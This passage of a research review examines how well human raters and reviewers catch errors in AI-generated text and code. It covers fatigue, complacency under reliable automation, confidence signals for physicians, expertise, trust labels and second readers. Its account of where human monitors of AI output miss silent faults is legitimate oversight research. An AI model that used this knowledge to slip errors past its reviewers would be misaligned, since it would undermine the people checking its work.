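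Research teams already try to prevent fatigue without knowing how much of it there is. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) split its annotation into batches of 90 items, partly to avoid tired annotators. A batch took 36.6 minutes on average, or about 24 seconds an item. But one annotator completed 24 batches, which would take more than 14 hours at the average speed. Limiting batch size doesn't limit an annotator's total workload unless researchers also limit how many batches each person can take.

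Over longer periods, practice may have the opposite effect. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) describes a project in which annotators checked whether sources supported model-written text, and a project lead audited samples of their work after successive rounds. Quality scores were mostly in the high nineties. They rose from round to round for summaries, as the annotators learned the guidelines, and fluctuated for text generated from tables. The scores probably overstate quality, because the auditor belonged to the annotators' own team and scores were lower where the audited sample was larger. Still, raters can plausibly improve over weeks even if their work gets worse over an afternoon.

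### Reviewing what agents and programmers submit

Programmers now review large amounts of code that models have written, and each change that works makes the next one seem to need less attention. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looked for signs that code reviewers grow used to approving. It found a behavioural sign, a steady linear trend in the approval rate with no sudden shift, but not the expected decline in the language of the reviews. The trend fits growing habit, but it also fits improving code or programmers learning which requests a model handles well. Telling these apart would require counting the defects that reviewers let through.

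*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) includes a small-scale count of misses by people who oversaw an AI agent's work. Some tasks contained a defect that produced no visible error. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident, and they stayed confident after seeing the outcomes of the previous round. Those who detected defects tended to spend longer on the task, but finding a defect itself takes time, so this doesn't show that working more slowly would have helped the others.

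The order of the tasks seems to have mattered more. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. If order made no difference, a gap that large would have a probability of about 3% under an exact test, which assumes that the 35 cases are independent. If the effect is real, one correct task was enough to undo most of the vigilance that a failure had produced. A reviewer with a queue of mostly sound changes would then be less watchful nearly all the time, however well rested she was.

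No known study has varied the number of model-written changes, notes or answers that reviewers receive and counted the faults they miss. Volume probably matters both because it leaves less time for each item and because repeated approval becomes a habit. Fewer items per hour would help a rushed reviewer, but one who is used to approving might benefit more from an occasional item with a known fault, so that she sees a failure before she stops expecting one.

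### The case for each kind of workload

Fatigue is the only factor with direct evidence from people judging text, and that evidence is one exploratory result on fake news. The best-established claim from the cockpit is that competing tasks produce complacency, but nobody has tested it on raters. Difficulty makes faults easier to miss in any task. However, the prescribing experiment counts against the idea that people depend more on the machine when a case is more complex, and no controlled comparison exists for text. Time pressure made experts rely more on an AI that read images, but the number of correct judgements the AI overturned did not detectably rise. Nobody has tested the effect of time pressure on people evaluating model text.

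An experiment on time pressure would need to base its time limits on how long the material takes to read. A 1,500-word consultation transcript takes about six minutes at 250 words a minute. A rater who has two minutes can't check a summary for missing facts, so her misses wouldn't be evidence of automation bias. Limits such as eight and sixteen minutes would let both groups read everything once. As with accountability, labelling half of the summaries as a doctor's work would show whether hurried raters read everything less carefully or rely more on the machine.

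## How does the system's reliability change what raters miss?

Reviewers can get used to approving good work, and researchers have long expected people to check a system less as it becomes more reliable. But a more reliable system also makes fewer errors for them to miss, so the finished work can improve even as their checking gets worse.

### Steady and changing reliability

The best-known evidence is in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which reports two flight-simulator experiments with 40 people. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described what appears to be the first experiment in more detail. Twenty-four adults steered with a joystick and managed fuel while a computer monitored four gauges for faults. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When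 the computer detected one, a red light came on and the computer fixed it. When it missed one, a green light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the fault and press a key.

In one group, the computer's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5%) for half of that group and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. In the other group, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes, so the average was about 72% in both groups. The researchers predicted that people would form a fixed opinion of a computer that always performed the same way and then stop questioning it.

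The results supported the prediction. The groups didn't differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block. After the fourth block, people whose computer's reliability changed caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people whose computer's reliability stayed constant still missed many. When the computer stopped detecting faults altogether for the last twenty minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up.

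Within the steady group, people whose computer caught 87.5% of faults did no worse than people whose computer caught 56.25%. This is weak evidence against the common belief that better systems make people careless, because the comparison apparently had only six people at each level and could have missed a large difference. The better computer also left people two faults to deal with every ten minutes, far more than a rater would see from a good model.

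The instructions may also have encouraged neglect. The researchers told people to focus on steering and fuel because the computer would handle the gauges, though they also said it wasn't completely reliable. In the 1993 paper, varying the reliability made no difference when monitoring was the only task, so a paid rater who only rates might not show the effect.

### One early failure and twenty successes

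*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) tested whether people learn more from a system's failures or its successes. In the second experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid named the cause and proposed a repair, which it carried out if the student agreed. Students could check the diagnosis by opening readings from the tanks and flow meters.

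Every student received a wrong diagnosis after either 5 or 20 correct ones. Half of the students had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start.

| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Early failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The early failure reduced commission errors, but the number of successes made no significant difference. The comparison depends on eleven errors, and if the early failure had no effect, an exact test gives a probability of about 5% for a gap this large. However, an earlier experiment by members of the same team also found that people who experienced a failure during training checked the aid more.

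Records of which readings the students opened show the same pattern. In the two groups that worked with the aid for two hours, students who had met the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to check its correct diagnoses, and the others opened 92.0%. Trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about twenty correct diagnoses to recover, but the students kept checking as much as before even as their trust returned.

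Of the eleven students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six hadn't opened every reading they needed. The other five had, but four of them couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered the normal nitrogen flow they would have seen if the aid had been right, when the reading had been much lower. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A log of which raters opened the source document can therefore overstate how many of them checked it.

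These results seem to conflict with those of Beck and colleagues, whose workers were no more careful after starting with three wrong suggestions. Feedback may explain the difference. In the capsule, a warning light stayed red until the student chose the right repair, so a student who accepted the wrong diagnosis soon found out. Beck's workers had to notice the wrong figures themselves, as raters of text usually must. An employer who includes items with known faults to keep raters alert would therefore have to tell them which ones they missed.

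### When people know which source is better

In Skitka's three written scenarios, students didn't have to look for the gauges, because they read what the gauges and the computer each showed.

In one experiment, 70 students imagined that they were flying a plane with two engines. The computer indicated a fire in the first engine, while the gauges showed that the second was failing. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to turn off, and before each choice read how often the computer and the gauges were right. The stated reliability levels were 50%, 80% and a top level that Skitka's report gives as 99% in one place and 90% in others. The airport was either near or far away.

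Students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, regardless of the risk, and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Skitka concluded that commission errors come mainly from failing to look at other evidence, since people don't discount evidence that is in front of them.

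Following the more reliable source was sensible, but it gives less certainty than one might think. Suppose the gauges are right 90% of the time and the computer 80%, their errors are independent, and exactly one engine is failing. When they disagree, the chance that the gauges are right is

0.9 × 0.2 ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69%

In the other two studies, only one source called for action. Sixty-nine students decided whether to stop a car that might be overheating, and 61 decided whether to shut down a nuclear reactor. The reactor study used only the 90% and 80% levels. Neither group preferred the computer overall, but both tended to side with whichever source called for action. The average choice about the reactor was 0.36 when the computer called for a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. The tendency was stronger when an overheating reactor could release radioactivity. In the car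 study, it disappeared when stopping meant pulling over in an unsafe part of town.

A rater who works with a second system could have the same bias, since only a flagged summary calls for action. If returning a summary has minor consequences and passing a bad one could hurt a patient, Skitka's results predict that raters will side with the flag even when their own reading is more reliable, and so overcorrect.

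The studies give less reason to expect that raters will weigh evidence well. Students read both reliabilities before every choice and had nothing to check, whereas raters seldom know how reliable a model is on a given question, let alone how reliable their own reading is. The Greek teachers who had the marked answers on the screen still moved towards the wrong grade.

### Is an aid below 70% worse than none?

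People who design alerts often cite a threshold of about 70% reliability, below which an aid is supposedly worse than no aid. The figure comes from a 2007 meta-analysis by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who pooled about twenty studies of imperfect diagnostic aids. They compared how well people did with and without each aid, and found that the benefit shrank as reliability fell, reaching zero at around 70%.

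People could avoid the harm by ignoring a bad aid, but they often keep using one that is no longer worth using, especially when they have other tasks.

An average across many tasks is only a rough guide to any one of them. The threshold must depend on how well people do alone. Someone who is right 95% of the time has little to gain from an aid that is right 80% of the time, while someone who is close to guessing might gain from one that is right 65% of the time.

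*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* describes an experiment with aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The two better aids improved people's performance. The 60% aid didn't, but that doesn't mean it made performance worse. People tended to give the aids too little weight, which was close to the best strategy with the 60% aid but lost much of the benefit the better aids could offer. So people can also underuse a very reliable aid, and the remedies for complacency might make that worse.

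The threshold is hard to apply to a model's text because a text's reliability depends on its length. In the evaluation by Asgari and colleagues, 1.47% of the sentences in model-written notes were hallucinated. If hallucinations occurred independently, a 20-sentence note would have a 74% chance of containing none, and a 40-sentence note a 55% chance. The same model would be above the threshold for short notes and below it for long ones. A doctor can also delete one false sentence and keep the other 39, so a note that counts as wrong may still save her time.

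The threshold makes more sense for a second system that passes or fails each text, but nobody has shown that it is 70% even in that case.

### A thousand outputs

The number of errors that raters miss can fall even as they get worse at catching them. Suppose that raters check 1,000 outputs from a system that is right 80% of the time, and miss 30% of the faulty ones. The developer then switches to a system that is right 98% of the time, and the raters relax and miss 60% of the faulty outputs. With both systems, they wrongly flag 5% of the correct outputs.

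| | System right 80% of the time | System right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 200 | 20 |
| Faulty outputs that pass | 60 | 12 |
| Faulty outputs flagged | 140 | 8 |
| Right outputs flagged by mistake | 40 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are right | 140 of 180 (78%) | 8 of 57 (14%) |

Fewer errors get past raters with the better system, although raters miss twice as large a share of its errors. This would be true even if raters approved everything, because only 20 errors would get through. The number of missed errors could still rise if people used the better system more. A hospital that used it for five times as many notes would again miss 60 errors.

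The share of flags that are correct falls mostly because faults are rare. If the raters had stayed as careful as before and missed only 30% of the faults, they would have flagged 14 faulty outputs and 49 correct ones, so 22% of their flags would have been correct. Carelessness accounts only for the drop from 22% to 14%. About six in seven flags are mistaken, so the people who receive them, such as editors or developers, may begin to ignore them, as people do with alarms that are usually false.

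Checking also becomes harder to justify. It raises the share of outputs handled correctly from 80% to 90% with the first system, but lowers it from 98% to about 94% with the second, because raters wrongly reject 49 outputs and catch only eight faults. Leaving aside the raters' time, checking the second system is worthwhile only if letting a fault through is more than about six times as bad as rejecting a good output. This is surely true of a wrong dose, but may not be true of a clumsy sentence in a newsletter.

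### Watching a generative tool fail

The doubling of the miss rate in that example is an assumption. The nearest experiment with generative AI measured how much people want to use a tool after seeing it fail, rather than the miss rate. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed each of 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

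Participants then saw new sketches and bid for the chance to have the tool reproduce each one from a prompt they would write. They earned 50 cents for each success. The researchers drew a price at random, and a participant whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth, so a bid indicates how likely they think success is.

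The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five, a statistically significant but fairly small drop. Going only by its record, a tool that succeeds nine times out of ten is worth 45 cents a try, and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25, so the record would have justified a drop of 20 cents rather than 6. Participants may have doubted their own prompts or disliked the risk of losing money, so bidding 27 cents for the best tool isn't necessarily a mistake. Still, the bids resemble the underuse of reliable aids in *Ironic efficiency*.

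The participants saw how each attempt turned out and then a summary with the overall error rate, so they didn't have to find any errors themselves. But raters have to estimate the error rate from the faults they notice. In Biro's exercise, 4 of the 18 drafts were faulty (22%), and physicians missed two-thirds of the faults, so the average physician would have noticed faults in only about 7% of the drafts. If reliance follows the error rate that people perceive, raters who miss more faults will trust the system more and may then miss even more.

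No known study has varied how often a model's text is wrong and counted the faults people miss. The simplest design would give every rater the same few faulty notes at the same points in the session and vary between groups how many of the other notes are faulty. Researchers would then compare the groups' miss rates on the shared notes, which would be equally hard for everyone.

Testing raters at realistic error rates takes a lot of reading. If 2% of notes are faulty, a rater has to check 50 on average to meet one fault, which takes five hours at six minutes per consultation transcript. Experimenters avoid the problem by planting many errors. The suggestions were wrong in four of the seven scored tables in Beck and colleagues' study, and GPT-4's answers were wrong a quarter of the time in Recchia and colleagues' study. If people become less watchful as faults become rarer, raters in these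 experiments are more careful than they would be with a good model.

### Which answer to doubt

Raters can't tell from an overall error rate where the errors are. Language models can fail at tasks that people find easy, such as counting the letters in a word, and succeed at tasks that people find hard. Researchers call this unevenness a "jagged frontier".

In Anthis and colleagues' experiment, average bids did not differ significantly between failures on simple diagrams (23 cents) and failures on complex ones (25 cents). The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, because they would make the tool seem unpredictable. They suggest that people may tolerate a strange pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. The pattern was easy to see here because the ten diagrams ran roughly from simplest to most complex, or the reverse, with all the failures at one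 end, which is rare with real errors.

Suppose a model answers 900 common questions with 99% accuracy and 100 unusual ones with 60% accuracy. It makes 9 errors on the common questions and 40 on the unusual ones, so its overall accuracy is about 95%. A rater has time to check 200 answers properly. If she picks them at random, she will come across about 10 of the 49 errors. If she checks all the unusual answers and 100 common ones, she will come across about 41. To see that the second approach is better, she needs to know the model's accuracy on each kind of question, not just its overall accuracy.

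This works only if somebody has measured the two rates and the rater can recognise an unusual question. The unusual questions may be the ones she knows least about. If she knows less than the model, she may check the answers that need checking and still miss the errors.

People in Parasuraman's simulator did better when the computer's reliability kept changing, with ten better minutes followed by ten worse ones. A language model's reliability is also uneven, but this may not keep raters alert, because a shuffled queue spreads the model's weak topics throughout the session and its error rate will seem steady. Grouping the queue by topic, which nobody seems to have tried, would make the error rate change as it did in the simulator and would also show raters when to be more careful.

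### Giving doctors a signal for each case

Another remedy is to attach a reliability signal to each answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 2026). In the trial, 72 physicians with training in AI each assessed six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. The researchers had put serious errors in three of the recommendations.

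In the trial's treatment group, the panel with the recommendation began with a general warning, which gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. Below that was a traffic light specific to the case. According to the plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered for the trial, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. The control group saw the recommendations alone.

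Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Reliability information seems to improve doctors' reasoning when a model advises them, although the benefit could be small. The score covers the quality of the whole answer, so it doesn't measure how many wrong recommendations the signals stopped physicians from accepting.

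The trial also can't show which signal helped, because every physician in the treatment group had both. The accuracy figure was the same for every case, and it was probably misleading, since the trial's recommendations were wrong half the time and ChatGPT's test accuracy is almost certainly better than that. The light could differ between cases, so it is more likely to have helped. Adding one group with only the accuracy figure and another with only the light would separate their effects.

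The errors in the study may have been easier for the light to flag than errors in a hospital would be, because the researchers had inserted them and GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it hadn't made. When a model makes its own mistake, it may be confident in the wrong answer, and other models that learned from similar text may agree with it. The average confidence could then stay high, and the light would not turn red for the errors that physicians most need to catch.

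Physicians may also come to rely on the light, as Lyell's students relied on their alerts, even though the panel still showed a standard safety warning when the light was green. A trial that used ChatGPT's own errors and counted how many of them physicians accepted under each colour would show whether people check less when the light isn't red.

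## Do training, expertise, trust in the machine or a second reader help?

An employer who can't make a model more reliable can still choose who checks its text, train those people, and ask a second person to look. Skitka tested training and a second person together in another of the experiments she reported to NASA. Her 144 students flew the same simulated aircraft as before, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student steered and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch for events while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

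The experimenters told every student that the gauges and map were always right, but trained them in three ways. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second group learned that they had to. The third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the students, the aid displayed the word "Verify" with every instruction.

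| Training | Wrong instructions followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 |
| You must check it, and here are the errors people make | 2.59 |

Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six, and none of the interventions significantly changed them. Only training significantly changed commission errors; the second person and the "Verify" prompt did not. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern when they published the experiment in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*.

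### What training changed

According to Skitka, students who learned about the errors followed fewer wrong instructions than either of the other groups. The published averages and standard deviations clearly support this for only one of those groups, where the difference is 1.25 errors, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 2.1 if each group had 32 crews (a crew is a pair or a single student). The difference from the students who had to check is 0.72 errors, but its interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.7, so it could be chance. The reported test statistic, F = 12.80, also seems to be a mistake. The averages and standard deviations give about 3.8, and 12.80 is close to one of the two numbers used to calculate it.

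The lesson about errors worked, but perhaps partly because it came with an order to check. The order alone may also have helped, but by too little for an experiment this small to detect. Even the best-trained students followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

Omission errors are probably harder to prevent through training because people get no cue to check for them. A student who knows about commission errors can check the gauges each time the aid gives an instruction, but to avoid omission errors, she has to keep watching them while she steers. Similarly, a rater gets no cue to look for missing content.

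The "Verify" prompt appeared with right and wrong instructions alike, so it didn't help students decide which ones to doubt. The traffic light that Qazi and colleagues showed to physicians could change from case to case, which may be why their signals improved physicians' reasoning while the prompt had no effect.

The same team had already tested physicians with much more training than Skitka's students. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports their randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations, and the other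 half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

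The errors affected only three of the six cases, so the loss on those cases was about 28 points if both groups did equally well on the other three. Some of that loss isn't automation bias, because the comparison group had correct advice on the same cases and no group worked without ChatGPT. If physicians would have scored 75% on the three cases unaided and 85% with correct advice, 10 of the 28 points would come from lacking correct advice and 18 from receiving wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the harm to those who did was probably greater than the average. The trial is also small, and its results cover 44 participants, six fewer than its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists.

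The trial shows that a model's errors can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise that also included training, in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations before using a chatbot. To measure what training does, researchers would have to withhold it from some people at random.

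The content of the training probably matters as well. In the space-capsule experiment by Manzey and colleagues, an early failure made students more careful. A course for raters could copy this by giving them texts with planted faults, including omissions, and then pointing out the ones they missed. No known study has compared such a course with a lecture.

### Do experts do better?

Unlike novices, experts can draw on their knowledge of what the right answer tends to look like. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether this knowledge protects radiologists. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, part of the standard scale for breast imaging. Each image came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

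| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists at different experience levels did almost equally well when the AI's suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced resisted it more than twice as often as the least experienced. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow suggestions that made a mammogram look more worrying than it was. But the most experienced group had only five people, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

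The radiologists made every reading with a suggestion on the screen, so the fall from 82.3% to 45.5% may not all be automation bias. If even experts often misclassify some of the 12 mammograms, part of the fall has nothing to do with the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, so the study measures how people respond to what they believe is an AI's advice.

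A later mammography study avoided both problems. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment by Yan Chen's team at Nottingham. Ten mammography readers judged cases alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. Of the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers caught a median of 71% when working alone and 39% with the tool. This drop is a clear omission effect in people doing their own job.

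False alarms had no such effect. On 14 normal cases that the tool had marked, readers correctly cleared more with the tool (39%) than without it (21%). They may have become more reluctant to recall patients with the tool, which would explain both results. Eye tracking recorded only a small change in how they viewed cases where the tool missed a cancer, from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations a second. The lack of a mark may therefore have changed how readers judged what they saw more than how much they looked, although these averages don't show whether anyone looked at the tumour itself.

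Results for experts are more encouraging outside mammography. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations, and counted nine that found automation bias and four that found little or none. Of the studies that found bias, five used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used experts on tasks that didn't match their work, and three used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker bias. These add up to ten studies, not nine, so one of the counts is wrong. All four studies that found little or no bias also used experts on realistic tasks.

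Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in earlier experiments came from people who had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. This is plausible, but the studies differ in too many ways to confirm it. The crowd workers had less knowledge, less motivation and more reason to hurry than the experts. Most of the studies that found bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging a case from complete data. And counting how many studies found bias could understate it among experts, because studies of experts are often small and small studies can miss real effects.

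Expertise probably reduces automation bias, since it helped in the mammography experiment and the survey suggests the same. But incentive can't be the whole explanation. Chen's readers missed cancers they could find without the tool, and the primary care physicians in Biro's exercise missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, although answering patients' messages is part of their job. Professional experience can even lead people to recall false evidence. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots describing their decisions on simulated flights were likely to "remember" cues they had expected but which were absent.

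There is little evidence on whether expertise helps people evaluate model text. In Song's study, only the least experienced physician left an invented splint in the discharge notes. In the experiment by Gertz and colleagues, senior radiologists did somewhat better than less senior ones, but the reports may not have been machine-written. No known study has given experts and novices the same model-written text with planted faults, with and without the source. Experts should have the biggest advantage in spotting missing content, because they can notice a gap without a cue on the page.

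### Trust in the machine

In Skitka's first experiment, students who trusted the aid more made more errors, as one would expect if trust leads people to check less. Students who believed that following the aid made their answers more accurate made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (0.59). Those who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often made fewer errors of both kinds (−0.35 and −0.44).

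The estimates in Skitka's table are of how often the aid failed, so a high estimate means low trust, and both results show that students who trusted the aid made more errors. Skitka calls the results contradictory because she reads the second pair of correlations as showing that students who thought the aid was reliable made fewer errors.

This still doesn't prove that trust caused the errors, because students who checked the gauges would have found more of the wrong instructions and so given higher estimates. The same doubt applies to the crowd workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment who were sceptical of AI and caught more wrong figures, and to the pilots who said they felt accountable.

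An experimenter can influence trust directly by changing the label on a text. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 40 people without medical backgrounds answers to health questions, some written by professionals and some by GPT-4o. They randomly labeled each answer "Human Authored" or "AI-Generated", regardless of who wrote it. Each person read 12 answers and rated their trust in each on a five-point scale.

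| | Average trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Label said human | 3.80 |
| Label said AI | 3.67 |
| Human wrote the answer | 3.62 |
| GPT-4o wrote the answer | 3.85 |

People trusted an answer slightly less if they thought an AI had written it, but more if an AI had actually written it. The paper gives two sets of statistics for each effect. For the label, the text reports p < 0.001 and an effect size of 0.39, while the results table reports p = 0.01 and 0.23. The text also calls the effect of the true author the smaller one, although the averages differ by 0.23 points for the author and 0.13 for the label. Both effects are small, and statistically significant in either version.

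Eye-tracking showed that people looked at the label more often when it said human and at the answer more often when it said AI. So a little distrust seems to make people read more closely. But the answers contained no planted faults, and trust ratings can't show whether the extra reading would have caught any. As with the Greek teachers, people's stated trust in a machine may also be a poor guide to how much they rely on it.

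Sun and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the same answers and labels. All eight gave higher ratings to answers labeled as human, and all preferred the answers that GPT-4o had written. A model used as a second reader may therefore share the biases of the person it is supposed to check.

### Why a second reader may miss the same fault

Two people should catch more events than one person if their mistakes are independent. Skitka's students missed about 31% of the unannounced events. Two students who each missed 31% independently would both miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or 0.6 events out of six instead of 1.85. With 48 pairs and 48 single students, the experiment should have detected a benefit that large, but it could have missed a benefit half that size.

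The disappointing result may be partly due to social loafing, with each student counting on the other. Skitka cites an experiment in which people made more than twice as many errors on a watching task in groups of three as they did alone. The co-pilots also had sums to do, which may have contributed. Even if both students had worked as hard as they could, they would still have been using the same aid, so whatever led one of them to stop looking was likely to affect the other.

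A false sentence that sounds right to one rater will probably sound right to others who read the same text, especially if they have similar knowledge and the same instructions. Some faults are therefore hard for everyone to spot, and adding readers does little to catch them.

For example, suppose three workers separately check each figure in the emissions tables, each misses errors as often as the workers in Beck's experiment did, and their misses are independent within each type of error.

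| Type of error | One worker misses it | Majority of three miss it | All three miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling-type | 18% | 9% | 1% |
| Breaks a reporting rule | 69% | 77% | 33% |

A majority vote halves the misses on the easy errors but increases them on the hard ones, because most workers get those wrong. Unanimity is an even worse guide. All three workers would accept a figure that breaks a rule 33% of the time and all three would reject it 3% of the time, so their unanimous verdicts on such figures would be wrong in about eleven cases out of twelve. In Biro's exercise, a real example with model text, most of the physicians missed each error, so a majority vote would have let all four errors through.

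Sending a text back whenever any of the three workers objects would catch more faults but also reject more good work. If each worker rejects 5% of correct outputs, at least one of the three will object to about 14% of them.

Two raters who accept everything without reading it agree perfectly, so the high agreement that dataset builders often report isn't necessarily a sign of accuracy, though readers tend to take it as one. Statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha correct for agreement expected by chance, but not for a mistake that everyone makes for the same reason. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models generally agreed better with the majority label of three human coders than with the individual coders. It warns that this doesn't necessarily make the labels more accurate, since the majority may have overruled a defensible minority reading.

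Agreement between raters is even weaker evidence if they have seen a machine's suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues found that all five annotators were significantly more likely to agree with one another when GPT-4's labels were already highlighted in the form. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators marked the topics in transcripts with and without a model's suggestions. Their labels overlapped with the model's by 43.9% on average when they worked alone and by 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. The paper concludes that the experts had anchored on the model. The suggestions clearly caused the change, though some may have been good ideas that the experts had overlooked. Either way, four experts who moved towards the same model provide less independent evidence than four who worked alone.

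A second reader can help if the two people read separately and then compare notes. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), annotators labelled texts as consistent or inconsistent, then discussed their disagreements. Of the labels they changed, 69.3% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one annotator had found a problem that the other had missed. Discussion let the annotator who had found the problem point to it, whereas a third reader brought in to break the tie might have missed it too.

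Two readers can't uncover a fault through discussion if both missed it, because they have nothing to disagree about. To catch more of these faults, the readers need different evidence. One could read the summary first and check its claims against the source, while the other reads the source first and lists what a summary should contain, much as Dietz proposes experts do.

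## Where does fluent open-ended text break the comparison?

Two readers can look at different evidence only if there is evidence besides the text. Skitka's student participants always had the gauges and the map, but a rater often has only the model's answer.

Whether a rater has evidence to check affects whether her mistakes count as automation bias. A student who followed a wrong instruction had neglected a gauge, but a rater who accepts a false sentence on an unfamiliar subject, with no source to open, has no evidence to neglect. She has guessed that the sentence is true because most such sentences are. If many raters accept it, researchers learn that the sentence is plausible and that these raters don't know the subject, but not how the raters treat evidence when they have it.

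### Giving readers something to check

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when readers do have something to check. The researchers asked 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Every question came with a response from "Theta", an invented model whose answers the researchers had prepared with real AI tools. Theta was right on four of the eight. Its answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search for themselves and didn't tell them whether any answer was right.

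| What came with Theta's answer | Participants who agreed when Theta was right | Participants who agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Sources lowered agreement with wrong answers and, if anything, raised it with right ones. Participants also agreed less with wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent). Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers had such contradictions. In one, Brazil was said to have more than two-thirds of South America's people, but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, which occurred on only three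 questions, so some of the gap may come from the questions themselves.

The top row of the table shows why agreement can't be read as reliance. When Theta's answers came with no support, participants agreed more often with its wrong answers than with its right ones. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group answered correctly, so many participants would probably have given Theta's wrong answer anyway. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, agreement doesn't distinguish a person who adopts advice from one who already held the same view, so the differences between rows are more informative than the percentages themselves.

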